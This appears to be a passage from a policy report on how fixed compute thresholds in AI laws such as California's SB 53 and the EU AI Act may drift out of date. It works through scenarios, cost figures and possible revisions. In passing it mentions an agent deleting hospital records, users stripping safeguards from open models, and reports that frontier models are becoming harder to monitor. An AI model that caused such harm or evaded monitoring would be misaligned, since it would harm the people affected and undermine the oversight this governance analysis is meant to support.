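Delay does the most harm if somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it, and nobody can reliably prove to another government that every copy is gone. Barnett also sees no clear point of no return, so officials may discover that a threshold was too high only after a developer has trained such a model. He therefore wants governments to act early. This makes sense for a ban meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, but it applies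 less directly to a law like SB 53, which mainly requires plans and reports. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments willing to settle for much lower assurance.

### If scale stays decisive

If the 10^26 threshold stays unchanged, its effect by 2030 will depend on where dangerous abilities appear. This could differ between abilities, so more than one of the following scenarios could be true at once.

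In the mildest scenario, the largest training runs remain the main source of danger, so the law misses few dangerous models. A new ability, such as breaking into hospital networks without human help, appears first in a model far above the compute threshold, and hospitals improve their defences before models trained with less compute catch up.

A compute threshold left at 10^26 operations would cover many models that aren't at the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 34 models cross 10^26 in 2028, but only about 15 new models that year are within a factor of ten of the largest. Based on Heim and Koessler's figures, a final training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $10 million by mid-2030. Medium-sized companies with unremarkable models would then have duties meant for frontier developers.

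Although the fixed threshold would cover old abilities less well over time, it would give earlier warning of new ones. In mid-2026, with the largest run at 25 times the threshold, a regulator has 2.9 years at g = 3 before others can match a new ability with a run below the threshold. If the largest run reached 1.6 × 10^30 operations by mid-2030, the warning would last 8.8 years. Even at g = 16, it would grow from 1.2 years to 3.5.

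Observers could recognise this branch because covered models would hold the top places in independent tests and account for most serious incidents. Developers of ordinary models would also send the regulator a growing number of exemption requests.

### If capability spreads below the threshold

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to scale could make frontier capability available to developers with much less money and compute. Governments would then have to either drastically increase their capacity to monitor AI or choose new targets for their rules. A strong regime might well choose to increase monitoring, but extra inspectors don't help with a model that no developer has to report.

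The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a similar world in its "Open Frontier" scenario. By 2030 open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, users can easily remove their safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would miss many of these models and everyone who modifies them. It would still apply to an older closed model, even though anybody could download an open model with the same abilities.

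Early signs would include models below the threshold performing as well as covered ones in independent tests, and the regulator learning about dangerous models from victims or journalists. Notifications might level off while the number of capable models kept rising. If developers were deliberately avoiding the law, their reported training compute would cluster just under 10^26 operations.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one in which a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open model in late 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China respond with a compute threshold, banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

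How long that ban would work can be roughly estimated from the story. The leading company's model, which the open one rivals, used five times as much compute as any earlier public model, and the largest of those had used well over 10^27 operations. Its total was therefore above 5 × 10^27, at least 50 times the ban's threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could match it with 10^26 operations after about 2.2 years, or in autumn 2029, counting from the end of the original run in mid-2027. At 16× a year, this would happen in late 2028. The story ends in mid-2029, so the ban would become outdated before then only at the fastest rates.

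### If agents do the damage

Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, another writes software that turns it into an agent, and a medical supplier uses the agent. The agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. The first company has filed every evaluation the law requires. The other two have no duties under a compute trigger, because neither trained a model.

In this scenario, the law does not cover the companies that decide what an agent may do and how quickly somebody can stop it. It also treats a developer whose large model only answers questions the same as one whose model controls other people's computers. Moving the compute threshold to 10^25 or 10^27 would change which developers file reports but would not cover the software company or the supplier.

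The regulator's files would look complete, but the regulator would learn about many incidents from the victims. Investigators would keep finding that whoever could have prevented the damage had no legal duty to do so. Some incidents might have no single culprit. "Open Frontier", for example, includes cascading failures among several agents.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed companions or agents as possible topics for its advice in November.

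### If the regulator revises in time

If the regulator reviews the threshold regularly and a correction takes effect within six months, the remaining shift in effective compute is 1.7× at g = 3 and 4× at g = 16. Some developers would briefly be on the wrong side of the threshold, including those who planned a run under the old figure and those who finished one just before the threshold was cut. That is a much smaller problem than a shift of 81× or more after four years.

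The revision still has to move the threshold in the direction that serves the law's purpose. Lowering it would add companies to those that submit notifications, and raising it would remove some. If the change corrected the error, independent testers would find fewer dangerous models that the law doesn't cover or fewer harmless ones that it does.

In one of Özcan and colleagues' endings, governments revise the rules in time. From 2031, a treaty lets licensed companies develop models up to a capability threshold, which member states review every year and can raise only by a supermajority. They raise it in 2032. After attackers try to steal a company's weights and blackmail two of its researchers into sharing algorithmic insights, the members suspend new licences and tighten security. Better algorithms don't make the threshold obsolete, because it measures capability.

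*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that regular revision is enough, because even an adjustable threshold leaves the law focused on models rather than companies. If agents are causing the damage, an up-to-date threshold still wouldn't cover the medical supplier.

### What published scenarios assume

Published scenario exercises come close to this case but barely cover it. The Government Office for Science builds its five scenarios from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The list doesn't include whether rules still apply to the right targets. The exercise deliberately leaves out British policy so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario.

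An outdated compute threshold would do limited harm in "Slow Burn", where defences mostly keep pace with attacks, and much more in "Open Frontier". Both have the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but "Open Frontier" scores higher on access to models (5, compared with 3) and lower on security (2, compared with 4). How widely an ability has spread and how well its targets can defend themselves may therefore matter more to a trigger than how advanced the best models are.

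When rules fail in these scenarios, it is usually because governments can't enforce them. In "Open Frontier", Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. In "Augmented Growth", a more hopeful scenario, allies agree on safety standards but have trouble confirming that other countries follow them.

Özcan and colleagues also focus on verification when their stories include compute thresholds. In another story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to ban open models trained with more than 10^27 operations. Both governments privately recognise the agreement's limits, but they worry about hidden military development, not the falling number of operations needed to train a dangerous model.

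*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, compares broad strategies by their risk of loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in. It rates an internationally coordinated halt to AI development as low-risk on the first three. Those ratings presumably depend on the halt working, but the paper also lists the viability of compute governance as an open research question.

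Another approach is to prepare for harm whether or not the law covers its source. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises the British scenarios for describing possible worlds instead of the actions and capabilities an emergency would require. It finds that scenarios involving the same type of threat differ about as much as those involving different types, so planners need to work through detailed cases. Such planning would help even if a trigger failed. For example, a hospital's backup records are useful whether the model that attacked it was trained with 10^24 operations or 10^27. But planning can't replace duties that might have prevented the attack.

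### Whether strength makes the error worse

A strong regulator might do more harm than a weak one if its trigger is outdated, first by using its staff badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds narrow regulators' attention to the companies that most deserve it. If the threshold covers the wrong companies, a conscientious regulator will still examine them thoroughly. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028, a regulator that spent equal time on each new model above 10^26 FLOP would spend more than half of that time on models outside the leading group.

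This is the weakest of the arguments, because a regulator with enough money can hire more people. Its evaluators also gain experience by testing ordinary models. The problem becomes serious if skilled evaluators are so scarce that even a well-funded regulator can't hire more.

A more worrying possibility is that people take compliance as proof of safety. If 98% of covered developers meet every requirement, legislators may reasonably conclude that the law is working, and hospitals and insurers may become less cautious. Critics can point to a weak regime's failure when companies ignore it, but a strong regime can miss half of the dangerous models and still have excellent compliance figures. The regulator could reveal the error by also testing models the law doesn't cover and publishing the results.

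Strict enforcement also gives companies more reason to keep their models below the threshold. Kumar and Manning mention that regulation could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive. A developer near the threshold would lose little by staying below it. Cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 reduces compute by a quarter, which three months of algorithmic progress would recover at g = 3. But the largest developer of mid-2026 would have to give up 2.9 years of progress to get below 10^26. Avoidance is therefore most likely among followers, which an outdated threshold already covers poorly.

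A strong regime can also put its effort into measuring the wrong quantity more precisely. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely. A regulator that started in mid-2026 would have them between early 2032 and mid-2034. If efficiency tripled every year, the amount of compute set by a fixed threshold would by then achieve what took about 420 to 6,600 times as much in mid-2026. The chips would still help catch false reports, but the regulator couldn't use them to determine whether a model below the threshold was dangerous.

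Caputo draws a similar lesson from changes in how developers train models. He thinks early, heavy regulation is ineffective when it rests on technical assumptions that may later change. But one of the remedies he discusses is building greater regulatory capacity, so he doesn't treat a strong regime as a problem in itself.

The best reply to these arguments is that a strong regulator has more ways to discover its mistakes. It can demand information, and in the EU it can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the threshold. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Long before an amendment takes effect, officials could learn from such answers that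 their rules need changing.

However, the Commission sent those questions to two companies whose incidents had already made headlines. Powers to request information are much less useful against a developer that officials have never heard of. A well-funded regulator could make up for this by regularly testing models the rules don't cover, especially open ones that it can download. But under California's SB 53, it would have no power to designate the dangerous models it found.

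Defenders of the existing thresholds can also argue that duties on the largest developers still cover much of the risk. Those companies usually reach new abilities first, and they have the money to run thousands of agents at once. A safety improvement at one of them can protect millions of users. This is a good reason to keep duties on the largest developers even after a threshold becomes outdated, but it doesn't justify exempting capable models below it.

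A weak regulator with the same threshold would usually be worse than a strong one, because it would miss the same models and also fail to control the ones it covered. A strong regulator makes an outdated threshold more harmful mainly when legislators see good compliance figures and conclude that revision is unnecessary, or when developers stay below the threshold to avoid costly duties.

### Whether 2026 fits the scenario

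The most serious known incidents of 2026 involved leading laboratories, the companies that compute thresholds were meant to reach. On its face, this counts against the idea that danger has moved below the threshold. It fits better with the view that scale is still decisive, or that agents are doing damage the law's duties don't address. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the main legal uncertainties were whether any duties applied to an unreleased model and whether the attack counted as a reportable incident, and a different compute threshold would not have settled either.

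The record is probably biased toward leading companies, though, because they keep detailed logs, attract outside investigators and sometimes publish what they find. A criminal who uses a modified open model does none of this, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. If grave incidents were equally common above and below the threshold, but investigators identified the model in 80% of the cases above it and 20% of those below, leading companies would account for 80% of the known incidents. The chance that five independent known incidents all involved them would be 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a record like that of 2026 would be unsurprising even if half of all grave incidents involved models the law doesn't cover.

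Kimi K3 shows that a model close to the frontier can probably be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This makes it plausible that capability will spread among models below the threshold, but it isn't evidence that the main harms now come from those models.

Strong enforcement also remains untested in 2026, since the Commission could impose fines only from August. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the Commission to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. As Uuk summarises them, these demands would make the regime much stronger but leave the threshold unchanged.
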